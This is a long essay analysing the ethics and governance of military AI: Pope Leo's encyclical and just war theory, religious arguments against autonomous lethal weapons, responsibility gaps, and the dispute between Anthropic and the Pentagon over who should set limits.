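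Pope Leo writes that the development and use of military AI must be subject to "the most rigorous ethical constraints", which seems to imply that some uses could meet them. He does not ask governments to give it up altogether. USCCB summarizes his requirements: a human being must always be accountable, with a clear chain of responsibility; lethal force must stay under "self-aware, responsible human control"; and countries must agree on a shared framework to curb the arms race and protect civilians. Catholic News Service's *What Pope Leo thinks about 'just war' theory* (2026) adds that he wants a "moral timeframe for making judgments", because AI can speed up military decisions until nobody has time to think about them.

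Even the Trump administration has endorsed the principle. Days after the release, Vice President JD Vance told Air Force Academy graduates that decisions over life and death "must be made by humans and not machines", according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo begins to update 'just' war theory* (2026). The harder questions are what counts as a human decision and who makes sure one takes place.

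### Whether the Pope rejected just war theory

The encyclical's most disputed sentence is about just war theory and has little to do with AI. Leo writes that the theory is "now outdated" because people have too often used it to justify any kind of war, but he preserves "the right to self-defense in the strictest sense".

*Spurning just war, Pope Leo ends Catholic 'permission slip' for conflicts*, a Reuters report in Arab News, described this as repudiating a teaching the Church had used since at least the fifth century. Maginnis, in his reply to the Pope in The Washington Stand, also read Leo as declaring the theory obsolete. *'Magnifica Humanitas' and the Just War Theory*, published in July by the Catholic media organization Word on Fire, conceded that Leo allows self-defense but called his overall position "functional pacifism," a phrase borrowed from the scholar Daniel J. Mahoney. It also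 asked which rules should guide the use of AI in war if the theory is outdated.

Tobias Winright, a moral theologian in Ireland, thinks Leo answers this by using the old rules. In *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?* (Winright, 2026), he points out that the encyclical applies several of just war theory's tests to AI weapons, including last resort and the duty to distinguish combatants from civilians. In a second article, *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?*, published by Catholic Moral Theology, he quotes the philosopher Edward Feser, who thinks Leo rejects the theory only when it is used to permit war for purposes other than strict defense. Anna Rowlands, a theologian who helped present the encyclical at the Vatican, told Catholic News Service that the Church needed something like "just war theory plus".

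The text supports this narrower reading. In a footnote, Leo cites the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, which permits "legitimate defense" by military force under strict conditions. He warns that some people stretch this to cover "preventive" attacks. A government that followed him could still repel an invasion but could not bomb a neighbor merely because the neighbor might become dangerous. The idea is also older than the headlines suggested. Religion News Service notes that during the Second World War, Pius XII called the theory of war as a means of solving international conflicts "out of date".

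Still, the Church has not settled how narrow the right of defense is. When 178 cardinals met in Rome on 26 and 27 June, Cardinal Víctor Fernández, the head of the Vatican's doctrine office, told them that "the very notion of legitimate defense must be better clarified", according to Aleteia (2026). He thought governments were using the idea as a pretext for disproportionate interventions. Peterson's *Cardinals describe candid discussions on war, synodality at Pope Leo's consistory* quotes an interview afterwards in which Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington said that "basically no war is just", but that "there are times when military force is morally legitimate". McElroy has given up the term "just war", but he still needs a way to decide which uses of force are legitimate. Leo told the meeting that reflection on self-defense needed to be "further developed", according to National Catholic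 Register's *Pope Leo XIV Closes Consistory With Appeal to Help World* (2026).

### Where Albert departs from the Pope

Albert takes the encyclical to say that war is morally unacceptable, and he disagrees. He grants that governments now have better tools for settling disputes peacefully. But some governments are determined to fight, and the technology that helps diplomats talk can also give an aggressor an advantage. Since wars happen anyway, Albert thinks that people have a duty to reduce the harm and that fighting sometimes does this better than pacifism.

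Much of this disagreement disappears on the narrower reading of the encyclical. Albert wants to protect innocent people from aggressors, and Leo permits that too. They disagree more seriously about how to prepare for war. Albert argues that if democracies abstain from military AI, they will give an advantage to governments and armed groups that recognize no ethical limits, and vulnerable people will suffer as a result. Leo wants to end the competition. He calls for "disarming" AI, by which he means freeing it from the mentality of "armed" competition. He also calls the belief that nuclear deterrence is indispensable to security "erroneous". Cusimano Love, who advises the Vatican's mission to the United Nations, finds no difference between Leo and his predecessor Francis on that point.

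Albert thinks the encyclical leaves "a narrow door open" for him, since a demand for rigorous constraints suggests military AI could be acceptable under them. He also cites a passage in which Leo encourages people to instill values and sound judgment in AI systems. But Albert admits Leo may have meant the constraints to hold back development, and says he respectfully disagrees if so. That interpretation is quite plausible, because one stated purpose of the constraints is to avoid "a race to develop such arms."

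The two men agree about autonomous weapons. Albert says that AI should not replace people in lethal decisions, whatever the strategic advantage. He points out that autonomous weapons are only one kind of military AI, so banning them does not require banning the rest.

Albert defends uses in which AI assists people. Software can go through far more data than an analyst and shorten the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Albert thinks it could also identify targets more accurately and better estimate harm to civilians. It could also detect last-minute changes. If a crew has permission to attack a parked truck and a bus full of people pulls up beside it, software monitoring the video might warn them in time. More precise attacks could reduce the need for heavier, less discriminating ones.

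He presents these only as possibilities. He says there is not enough evidence that faster targeting reduces civilian deaths, and that the wars in Gaza and Iran support the Pope's warning. This is an honest concession, but it weakens his case considerably. If nobody knows whether military AI spares civilians, his case depends mainly on what adversaries would do with an advantage. That may be a good reason to develop the technology, but it does not show that any particular use of it is humane.

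### The conditions

Albert sets five conditions for military AI: meaningful human control, auditability and accountability, rigorous testing, legal review, and democratic oversight. He wants enforceable laws that require all five and ban fully autonomous weapons.

He thinks the existing rules are too weak. The main international commitments, such as the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, are not binding. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons but does not define "appropriate". It also focuses on the weapons themselves, although AI can introduce errors much earlier in the kill chain.

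Albert also worries about the direction of policy. He cites reporting that the Pentagon was revising its targeting doctrine to include "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Under the previous doctrine, a human initiated the action. The revision also aims to "increase the tempo of operations", and Albert calls it "a step in the wrong direction".

Albert would have Congress fund military AI programs only if the Pentagon showed, in mandatory reports, that it was meeting the conditions. Congress would suspend money for systems that failed and hold the responsible officials to account. The United States would also require countries to meet the standards to take part in its defense purchasing, intelligence sharing and joint operations. He expects authoritarian governments to refuse such rules but wants democracies to adopt them among themselves anyway.

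That arrangement could keep allies from undercutting one another, but it is unlikely to stop the arms race with China or Russia, which Albert hopes it might do. He also wants the law to define "meaningful human control" so that nobody can interpret it flexibly, but he does not offer a definition. Much depends on that definition, as the following three uses show.

### Three uses under Albert's conditions

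Suppose software reads 10,000 intercepted messages and passes 50 to an analyst. Albert would allow this because the software attacks nobody, but his conditions would still matter. The analyst never sees the other 9,950, so someone has to test how often the software discards an important message. The military would also need records that let an investigator trace a mistaken attack back to a misread message. Legal review would help less with Anthropic's other red line, the mass surveillance of Americans, which Albert does not discuss. Amodei worried about surveillance that is already legal, so a lawyer might find nothing wrong with such a program.

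Albert's conditions matter most when software proposes targets to a commander. If it proposes 200 targets during an officer's eight-hour shift, the officer has 2.4 minutes for each. If 5 percent of the targets, or 10, are mistakes, an officer who catches half of the mistakes lets five through, and one who approves everything lets all ten through. Both officers would satisfy a rule that requires only human approval of each attack. A better definition of meaningful control would be based on how many errors people catch, which the military could measure by slipping false targets into exercises.

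More time would not always help the officer approving a strike. If an old database lists a clinic as a barracks, the officer may see the building the software described and have no reason to doubt the label. Albert acknowledges that it would be "exceedingly difficult" for the officer to find an error made early in the chain. The audits and tests he proposes therefore have to cover the data and the earlier software.

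Albert would forbid attacks without human approval, however thoroughly the weapon had been tested. This rules out a weapon like the Harpy, which chooses its own target after launch. It is less clear whether he would forbid the automatic guns that defend ships, which he does not discuss. The sailor in charge of such a gun only monitors it, and Albert objects to that role in the new targeting doctrine. He could reasonably make an exception for guns that fire only at missiles, since destroying a missile does not normally kill anyone. A law based on his article would need to cover these guns.

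### Would the limits slow the United States?

Supporters of faster development can cite Frank Kendall's warning that a force with a human in the loop will lose, and a defeated force cannot protect anybody. The Catholic journalist Phil Lawler raises a related worry in *No, the just-war tradition is not 'outdated'*. He suggests that moralists should think harder about striking first, because a country that hesitates today may not survive.

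Albert does not say how much his limits would slow the military down. He argues only that the country should proceed cautiously, and that developing military AI under tight rules is less risky than pausing. He could give a stronger reply, because most of his conditions would not slow anyone down during a battle. Testing and legal review happen before a weapon enters service, and audits mostly happen after an attack. Only human approval takes time while the enemy is attacking, and that matters mainly where seconds count, as in missile defense. An exception for missile defense would answer much of the objection about speed in battle. Testing and legal review could still delay a weapon by months or years, so a rival might have it first.

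Limits may also have military benefits. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that for eighty years the Western alliance has drawn strength from its moral legitimacy and shared values. An ally that blames American software for a massacre might stop sharing intelligence or close its bases, which would hurt the United States in a long war. Keeping allies' trust would do little, however, to help a ship's crew with a missile thirty seconds away.

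### Would the limits hold in a real war?

Critics on the other side doubt that human control would survive the pressure of fighting. Albert shares some of this doubt, and writes that oversight means little if people are "mechanically rubber-stamping" decisions because they have no time. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that, besides time pressure, automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer, replaces judgment with deference. Commanders also develop their judgment through practice, so those who rely on AI may gradually lose the ability to see when it is wrong. If that is right, officers could obey a law requiring human approval while becoming less fit to give it.

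Schwarz (2026) raises a more basic objection in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*. She thinks people should start by asking whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to "a more violent future", instead of asking how to make weapons comply with the law. Albert's conditions mostly address legal compliance.

He proposes to enforce the limits by writing them into law and making funding depend on compliance. This would improve on internal policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite, as it did with its targeting doctrine. But the Pentagon would be writing the reports that determined its own funding. Congress would also have to be willing to cut off a system that troops were using in combat, and few members would want to vote for that. Independent tests before a system enters service would probably work better, because Congress could then refuse the money without taking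 anything away from soldiers in the field.

Even if all five conditions were met, they would do little to address Leo's fear that AI makes wars easier to start. Democratic oversight comes closest, but Albert applies it to military AI programs and proposes no new check on the decision to go to war. A government could test its targeting software thoroughly, keep an attentive officer in charge of every strike, and still start a war it would have avoided if more of its own soldiers had been at risk. Albert does not claim to have resolved this, and writes that he is "unable to rest easy" in his conclusion, largely because of the encyclical.

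## The argument that a machine must never decide to kill

Albert would forbid any attack that a human had not approved, whatever advantage it gave, but most of his article is about the military AI he would allow. Other religious writers have tried harder to explain why the ban should be absolute. Two of them made the case in conservative publications, whose readers one might expect to side with the Pentagon.

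Andrew T. Walker is dean of the School of Theology at the Southern Baptist seminary in Louisville, Kentucky. National Review published his article *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War* on 8 March 2026, as the war with Iran was beginning and shortly after the Pentagon turned on Anthropic. Walker wrote that "AI should not kill enemies; soldiers should," and he was glad that companies like Anthropic were resisting.

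Charles Camosy, a Catholic moral theologian, wrote his column for the Washington Examiner on 5 August, as part of a series on old questions that AI has reopened. The column mentions neither Anthropic nor the emails. But in March he was one of four main writers of the brief that Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) filed with the D.C. Circuit in support of the company. Fourteen scholars signed it.

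These writers tend to mix four arguments: that a machine cannot make the moral judgments the rules of war require, that killing people on the basis of data denies their dignity, that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the result, and that killing without a human agent removes a restraint on war. A good way to test each argument is to ask whether it would still hold for a hypothetical weapon that makes fewer mistakes than a good soldier.

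### Moral judgment

The brief's main argument about weapons comes from just war theory. Whenever soldiers use force, a person has to judge whether it is proportionate to the military goal and whether it spares noncombatants. These judgments must be "particular", made about the specific attack. The scholars call them "prudential—not mere pattern matching", meaning that they require practical wisdom about the circumstances and cannot be made just by applying a rule. If a weapon attacks without any person making these judgments, "by definition" the attack cannot be just.

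Suppose an enemy convoy is about to cross a bridge where three people are fishing. Destroying the bridge would delay the convoy by a day. A day's delay and three lives have no common unit, and whether destroying the bridge is right depends on what the convoy would do with that day. Camosy mentions ASIMOV, a government program to develop benchmarks for the ethical difficulty of autonomous weapons' tasks. He expects it to produce scores for how likely a target is to be a civilian and for whether a given number of civilian deaths is "worth it". A weapon that relied on such scores would apply a weighting that somebody had chosen months earlier without knowing anything about this bridge.

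Camosy responds to the claim that AI will make fewer mistakes by saying that these judgments "absolutely require a human being", but he does not say why. If he means that a machine would judge worse than a person, a weapon with a better record than soldiers would refute his prediction. He may instead mean that a machine's output never counts as a judgment. No record could refute that, but he would then have to explain what is wrong with a machine that reliably reaches the right answer without judging, since the people fishing on the bridge would presumably care more about the answer than about how it was reached.

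The brief also concludes too quickly that the need for human judgment requires a complete ban. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon does make a judgment, but makes it early. Artillery crews fire at places they cannot see, and someone may walk into the area while the shell is in the air, but nobody says the crew made no judgment. A commander can know nearly everything a weapon might meet in an hour of searching a small area of open sea, but not in two days of searching a city. The argument therefore supports strict limits on where and for how long a weapon may search for targets. It supports a total ban only if a commander's judgment could never be specific enough, and the brief does not show that.

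### People also err and commit crimes

Supporters of autonomous weapons compare them with human soldiers, who are often frightened and exhausted. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, reported that it was diving toward them. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), who fought in Afghanistan with an Army Ranger platoon, acknowledges soldiers' mistakes just as frankly but still argues for human judgment.

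Soldiers also kill civilians on purpose, as American soldiers did in 1968 when they murdered hundreds of people in the Vietnamese village of My Lai. Jeffrey Bishop, a philosopher and doctor who opposes autonomous weapons, told Camosy (2026), in *Just war theory in the age of AI weapons*, that supporters believe these weapons could remove human error and frailty and might prevent another My Lai.

If soldiers wrongly killed civilians in 30 of every 1,000 attacks and machines did so in 10, refusing to use the machines would mean 20 more wrongful attacks per 1,000. The scholars in effect accept this, because they oppose autonomous weapons "even if shown to be perfectly reliable".

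An average can mislead, though, because a thousand drones running the same model share the same flaw and may all repeat it before anyone notices, whereas soldiers make different mistakes from one another. It would also be hard to show that a weapon was more accurate than soldiers. The brief mentions the self-driving car company Waymo, which expects its cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. Outsiders can check a claim like that because police and insurers count crashes, but nobody keeps a comparable count of soldiers' wrongful shots.

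The autonomous weapons in use now fall far short of that standard. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. The drones were beyond their operators' control, and AI guided them toward fuel canisters near a petrol station. One miscalculated its flight path and exploded near three people who were running for shelter, killing all three. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians.

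### Dignity

Walker writes that an enemy is "a person, not simply a dataset". He bases this on the Book of Genesis, where God makes human beings in his own image. To kill justly, he argues, a soldier has to recognize the enemy as someone accountable for their actions. A secular version of the argument is that a machine attacks someone because a few signals, such as body heat or the location of a phone, match a pattern, without anyone considering whether that person should die.

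More accurate machines would not weaken this argument, because even a perfect classifier would only be sorting people into categories. But the same objection applies to much besides autonomous weapons. A bomber crew at 30,000 feet may know only a set of coordinates. Walker would let AI identify legitimate targets as long as a human authorizes the attack. But an officer who approves 200 targets in a shift may know nothing about them beyond what the software reports, so those people are also killed on the basis of data. Human approval respects their dignity only if the officer has the time and information to think about them as people, and Walker does not require either.

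The argument is most practical when an enemy wants to surrender. Camosy's favorite story about the Second World War is that German soldiers near the end preferred to surrender to the Americans rather than the Russians, because they knew the Americans would respect their dignity. Soldiers who cannot surrender to a drone have good reason to keep fighting. But a better machine might recognize raised hands and hold its fire, so this part of the argument, unlike the rest, depends on what machines can do.

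The description of people reduced to data does not quite fit the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, because the drones were searching for fuel canisters and the three people they killed were not in the data.

### Responsibility

Joseph Vukov, a philosopher who helped write the brief, asked what happens when an autonomous weapon makes a bad decision with no human involved. "Whom do you blame?" he said in Crux's *Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic* (2026). Camosy likewise said in The Catholic University of America's *Autonomous Weapons vs. Moral Agents* that algorithms cannot be morally responsible for taking lives. He also doubted that a swarm of drones choosing whom to kill should be called war, which the Catholic tradition has always understood as something people do.

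The philosopher Robert Sparrow, interviewed in September for Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), gave this argument its best-known form in 2007. He argued that in a just war, someone must be responsible for each death. When an autonomous weapon chooses its target, the programmers may have warned that it would sometimes behave unpredictably, the commander did not pick the target and could not foresee the choice, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. If nobody can be held responsible, he concluded, it is wrong to use the weapon.

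The usual reply is that commanders answer for the weapons they deploy, and in many cases this is plainly right. A post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre points out that people who deploy a weapon knowing it will probably commit war crimes are responsible for those crimes. Responsibility also seems clear in the Zaporizhzhia attack, where somebody decided that fuel canisters were targets and sent drones into a city with nobody able to control them. Moffett thinks that treating every fuel canister as a target is probably a war crime.

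Responsibility is harder to assign when a careful commander uses a well-tested weapon and it makes a mistake nobody could have foreseen. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so there may be no crime to prosecute. The philosophers Simpson and Müller answer Sparrow by looking at how engineers treat failure. Suppose engineers build a bridge to withstand anything short of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood. If such a flood destroys it, nobody is to blame. If it collapses in ordinary rain, the builders are to blame, and if it collapses because the owner let overloaded trucks cross it, the owner is. Simpson and Müller argue that weapons can also have a tolerable rate of failure. People would be responsible for setting that rate and keeping to it, but some deaths would be nobody's fault.

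In principle this seems right, and it closes most of the gap. But people who use a bridge benefit from it, while the civilians put at risk by an autonomous weapon often get nothing from it. An army would find it very easy to accept a high risk of other people's deaths.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard have suggested closing the rest of the gap by agreement. As Chomanski (2023) describes their proposal in *A Moral Bind?*, a military could use an autonomous weapon only if someone had accepted responsibility in advance for anything it did that nobody could predict. Investigators would then at least know who had accepted responsibility. But an officer ordered to sign has not really accepted it, and a signature does not make someone guilty of an accident.

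Other writers would rely on institutions. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) blames accountability gaps on institutional choices rather than on the technology, and warns that being able to trace a decision is different from having someone answer for it. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations* (Chateigner, 2026) examines eight cases from 1988 to 2025 and finds that no single safeguard was enough. Its recommendations include named roles and audits with undisclosed tests. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) denies that autonomous AI creates a responsibility gap.

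Human decisions do not guarantee accountability either. Everyone knew who had given the order on the Vincennes, but the Navy court-martialed nobody, and the captain later received a medal for his time in command.

If machines became more accurate than soldiers, they would cause fewer wrongful deaths, but a larger share of those deaths would probably be accidents that nobody could have foreseen. Sparrow's argument would therefore still apply, but only to a small number of deaths. That is a good reason to settle who is responsible before using such a weapon, but a weaker reason to reject one that saves lives.

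Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thinks this discussion is too narrow. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, which appeared on 28 September, she complains that scholars have written a great deal about the responsibility gap without resolving it. She says they keep treating it as a question of system design or legal compliance, and that "not all that is lawful is necessarily ethical". The Latin roots of "responsibility", she points out, mean to pledge something in return. On her account, being responsible means answering to other people, which requires treating everyone affected by the use of force as a human being.

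Schwarz's standard explains why the families in Zaporizhzhia are owed an answer even if a court would convict no one. A commander who relied on an opaque model might be able to tell them that the drone had attacked but not why. A more accurate model would not help with that, but one that people could understand might. The standard is also very demanding. Many commanders who approve strikes themselves never answer to the families, so it rules out much of modern war along with autonomous weapons. She may well intend this. In *On the new demise of ethics*, Schwarz (2025) had already written that ethics "has taken a leave of absence" from militaries that are building themselves around AI.

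### A restraint on war

Walker also thinks killing ought to be hard to bear. In National Review, he argues that a machine that never feels "the weight of killing" cannot be humane, and that knowing what war involves makes people fight less often and with more restraint. He fears that letting algorithms decide who dies would lead to "the bureaucratization of killing". Pope Leo has a closely related worry, that AI makes wars easier to start.

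Walker's evidence is that drone operators have suffered moral injury, lasting distress over what they have done. But this is also a reason to replace them with machines. A co-founder of Foundation, a company that makes robot soldiers, claims "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers", according to Camosy. Walker has to argue that it is better for someone to carry that burden than for nobody to. That view is not absurd, since most of us would be disturbed by a judge who felt nothing when passing a death sentence, but it asks a lot of a twenty-year-old drone operator.

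Bishop argues more convincingly that people can show mercy. He told Camosy that a good battlefield leader might find a way to avoid killing even enemy combatants. The My Lai massacre supports both sides. A machine that followed the laws of war would never have started the killing, but if its commanders had designated everyone in the village an enemy, it would have continued until they were all dead. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, saw the massacre, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked.

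People can refuse orders, and Hill and Gerras gave this as one reason why Russia and China would want autonomous weapons. The obedience that makes these weapons attractive to a dictator also makes them dangerous to everyone else. A ruler could do more with obedient weapons if they were also accurate, so this is probably the argument for a ban that improvements in AI would strengthen most. Camosy wants the law to protect members of the military who refuse to deploy autonomous weapons. That protection is worth having, but it restrains a government only as long as the government needs those people.

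The claim that human suffering restrains governments from going to war is less certain. Governments can already attack from a distance with cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, at little risk to their own soldiers. A ban on autonomous weapons would still allow both.

### Weapons faster than people can judge

For decades, automatic guns on warships have fired without a person approving each shot. Emil Michael gave Pirate Wires a newer example, the planned Golden Dome missile shield. Some of its interceptors would be in orbit, and the system would have about 90 seconds to find an incoming missile, tell it from a decoy and shoot it down. Michael said no human crew could do this from space, and that Anthropic had been open to the point.

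The missile defense example is a good reply to anyone who rejects all automatic weapons, but it hardly affects the four arguments, which are about killing people. Concerns about dignity and mercy don't apply to shooting down a missile. Walker and Camosy could therefore allow automatic missile defense without contradicting themselves, although the brief makes that position a little harder to defend by citing the American bishops, who say it is essential that people control "any weapon system".

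Such an exception would still carry some risk. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Restricting a weapon to missile targets protects people only if the weapon and its crew can recognize a missile.

A person might also supervise a fast weapon without approving each shot. New Oxford Review's *‘Target’ or Man?* asks whether it is enough that someone can abort an attack, or whether a person must actively choose to kill. Walker requires a human to authorize deadly force, so for him an officer who only watches would not be enough. The brief is less clear, because it opposes weapons that attack without "meaningful human oversight", and some people would say that a watching officer provides it.

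Walker is also mistaken when he writes that human authorization is the stated policy of the American military. The policy has the loose wording that Albert complained about, and Crux quotes a 2018 government paper that says no fixed level of human judgment applies to every situation. American law does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons either.

### Camosy on Russia and China

Camosy's critics say he is naive because the United States is in a prisoner's dilemma and will fall behind if it holds back. He quotes a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which says neither the Pope nor Congress can put "this genie back in the bottle".

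Camosy admits that these critics "have a point". He accepts that the United States may lose ground, either to Russia and China or to armed groups that will buy the weapons as they get cheaper. But he thinks that moral limits always carry this risk. People who condemn the bombing of Dresden and Hiroshima can admit that it achieved a military goal and still deny that a legitimate goal justifies every means of reaching it.

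Camosy is right to admit that restraint has drawbacks. A table of payoffs can show that an act is advantageous, but not that it is permissible. His comparison with Dresden, however, is weaker than it looks. He describes those bombings as the intentional killing of women and children, and forbidding them protects civilians. Forbidding a weapon that was more accurate than soldiers would lead to more civilian deaths. To treat the two alike, he has to show that autonomous killing is wrong in itself, which returns him to the arguments about judgment and dignity. American restraint might also harm civilians in a country that an aggressor overruns, as Albert feared.

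Camosy does not want the United States to act alone, however. He supports the UN's efforts to restrict autonomous weapons, partly because he thinks many of the people building them are "not moral monsters" and feel trapped by what other countries might do. He takes hope from diplomacy over nuclear weapons and land mines, although the strongest military powers never joined the land mine treaty. At home he backs a bipartisan bill that would require meaningful human control and, for five years, require AI-generated targets to be checked against a source that does not use AI. That check would also catch some errors in decision-support systems, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not address. He blames greed for much of the weapons' development, so he wants investors to move their money elsewhere.

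### Why Amodei's objection could lapse

In his February statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that AI was not yet reliable enough for them, but he never argued that a machine must not decide to kill. He had offered to help the Pentagon make AI more reliable through research, and the Pentagon had not accepted.

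In one passage, Amodei does sound like the brief. He wrote that without proper oversight, these weapons could not be relied on for the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). But the scholars think no machine could ever supply that judgment, while Amodei meant that machines could not yet be trusted to do so.

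The scholars knew about this difference when they supported him. Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists call their position "more strident" than Anthropic's. Brian Green, another main author, told Crux that Anthropic does not completely reject future use of its AI in such weapons, whereas the Church does. He thought the two might one day disagree, "but for now our visions align".

For now, both positions lead to the same contract clause. Amodei's is easier for the Pentagon to accept because testing could in principle satisfy it, but someone would have to decide how much reliability is enough. The scholars' position requires no such threshold, and no new model can make it obsolete. But the scholars must persuade people who do not share their view of human dignity, some of whom will point to the lives that a better weapon could save.

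But Amodei was worried about more than reliability. His January essay warned about totalitarianism and the abuse of AI by democracies, and a government that no longer needs soldiers to obey it is dangerous no matter how well its weapons work. If he still believes that, making Claude more reliable would remove only one of his reasons for refusing.

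## Who should set the limits: companies, the Pentagon or Congress

Amodei, Albert, Walker and Maginnis all opposed letting today's AI decide whom to kill, and the Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. They disagreed about who should have the power to enforce that limit. The day before Hegseth's deadline, Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, asked whether the executive branch, private companies or Congress should set the guardrails for military AI. Maginnis soon made a more drastic proposal, that the government own its most sensitive military AI to avoid disputes with suppliers.

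### The supplier's terms of sale

A company can ordinarily decide what it sells and on what terms. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, applied this rule to Anthropic in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, an essay for The Guardian on 3 March (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). They wrote that both sides should be free to trade with whomever they want, subject to the usual rules on federal contracting. Anthropic could refuse two uses, the Pentagon could buy elsewhere, and only the Pentagon's "vindictive threats" were out of place. A group of defense and AI leaders made a similar point in a letter on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. They thought it raises serious First Amendment concerns when a military department forces a company to accept terms by threatening to destroy its business.

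This is a good argument against punishing Anthropic, but it does not make the company's limits effective, because a supplier's ban covers only its own product. Sanders and Schneier point out that users prefer the best model to the second or even the tenth best only about six times out of ten. The Pentagon had also deployed dozens of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's help, and which the maker cannot take back.

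Claude was harder to replace than those figures suggest, since in September the Pentagon still had about a tenth of its classified AI work to move. A refusal can therefore delay the military. But OpenAI signed its agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic, so the refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of AI for long.

Sanders and Schneier also think that Anthropic's stand was "primarily posturing" and that it had commercial value for a company that sells itself as the trustworthy choice. They note that Anthropic signed a partnership with Palantir in 2024 and knew what kind of customer the Pentagon was. They add that tanks and hand grenades do not come with ethical guardrails.

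### The charge of selective ethics

Scott Rutter, a retired Army lieutenant colonel who commanded an infantry task force in the invasion of Iraq, makes a harsher version of this criticism in *Selective Virtue* (2026), published in Small Wars Journal. He calls Anthropic's position "risk management dressed as moral philosophy." He quotes Amodei's forecasts that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Anthropic still develops and sells the technology as fast as it can, and Rutter argues that a company willing to do this to office workers cannot claim moral authority over the military. He adds that Claude supported the campaign against Iran, in which U.S. forces struck more than 1,700 targets in the first 72 hours.

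The point about jobs may be a fair criticism of Anthropic, but it has little bearing on the red lines. A company can treat workers badly and still be right that its model should not choose targets, and Rutter calls the company's concerns about weapons and surveillance legitimate. His point about Iran is weaker. Anthropic objected to taking people out of the decision, and it can consistently help officers fight a war while refusing to replace them. An opponent of the war might find that a strange place to draw the line, but Rutter does not want AI companies to stop supplying the military.

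He is more persuasive about who should set the rules. Borrowing the phrase "regulation by contract" from legal scholars at Lawfare, he complains that procurement officers and companies negotiate the rules for AI in war, so that a founder's moral views can become national policy. He proposes instead a standing panel of AI companies, military and intelligence leaders, members of Congress, lawyers and civil liberties advocates. It would set binding standards for human control over lethal force, for domestic surveillance, and for audits before a system goes into combat. It would also decide what contractors owe workers replaced by government-funded AI.

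Rutter does not explain what would make the standards binding. The Pentagon could ignore a panel without legal powers, which only Congress could grant. The panel would also give companies a formal role in writing the rules, which is part of what he objects to, although he would rotate their seats to limit their influence.

### What the Pentagon's own rules require

Emil Michael objected to leaving the military's rules "in the hands of one private company" (CBS News, quoted in Toh and Mullins, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, 2026). His argument is strong because voters can remove a government, whereas nobody outside Anthropic chose Amodei. Nadella gave the HoloLens signers a similar answer. Company limits also pose a practical problem because military software often combines several companies' models. If three suppliers each imposed different limits, an officer might have to satisfy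 all three contracts in the middle of an operation.

Michael says the Pentagon should decide, within the law. How much protection that offers depends on what the law requires, and the Pentagon itself wrote the main rule governing its autonomous weapons.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but has not clearly defined the phrase. Senior officials must review a new autonomous weapon before development and again before troops receive it, though some weapons are exempt, including supervised guns that defend ships against missiles. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, so one that finds and attacks its own targets can enter service if the reviewers approve it.

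A defense secretary can rewrite the directive, and officials can waive its safeguards. Congress tightened this slightly in the defense law for 2026. The Pentagon must now report waivers to the congressional defense committees and explain which weapon each one covers, why it was necessary and how long it should last, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The Institute for Law & AI counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in that law, many meant to speed up adoption. Congress still leaves the Pentagon to set most of its own standards. For example, the law orders the department to set up a steering committee on advanced AI and to write a framework for assessing the models it uses.

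The laws of war bind the Pentagon, but no American statute requires a person to approve each attack. So when the Pentagon asked suppliers to accept all lawful uses, it was asking them to rely largely on a policy it could change without consulting them.

### How technology companies changed Pentagon buying

Michael also assumes that the Pentagon makes its rules independently of the companies it buys from. In July, investigative journalist Bernice Yeung described a much closer relationship in *The rise of the military-technology complex*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. She writes about defense contracting in general. She mentions the Anthropic dispute when discussing employee protests, but does not mention the emails. According to an editor's note, she has joined a copyright settlement under which Anthropic will pay authors.

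She begins in 1993, when the deputy defense secretary, William Perry, invited about two dozen defense executives to dinner and told them to plan for deep and lasting cuts. Over the next two decades, mergers reduced the industry from more than 75 firms to five, which now receive about a third of the Pentagon's annual contract spending. Silicon Valley had grown with defense money, but its new companies found selling to consumers more profitable. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, blames the 1993 dinner for separating commercial innovation from defense. In a 2024 essay he called for faster buying and deregulation.

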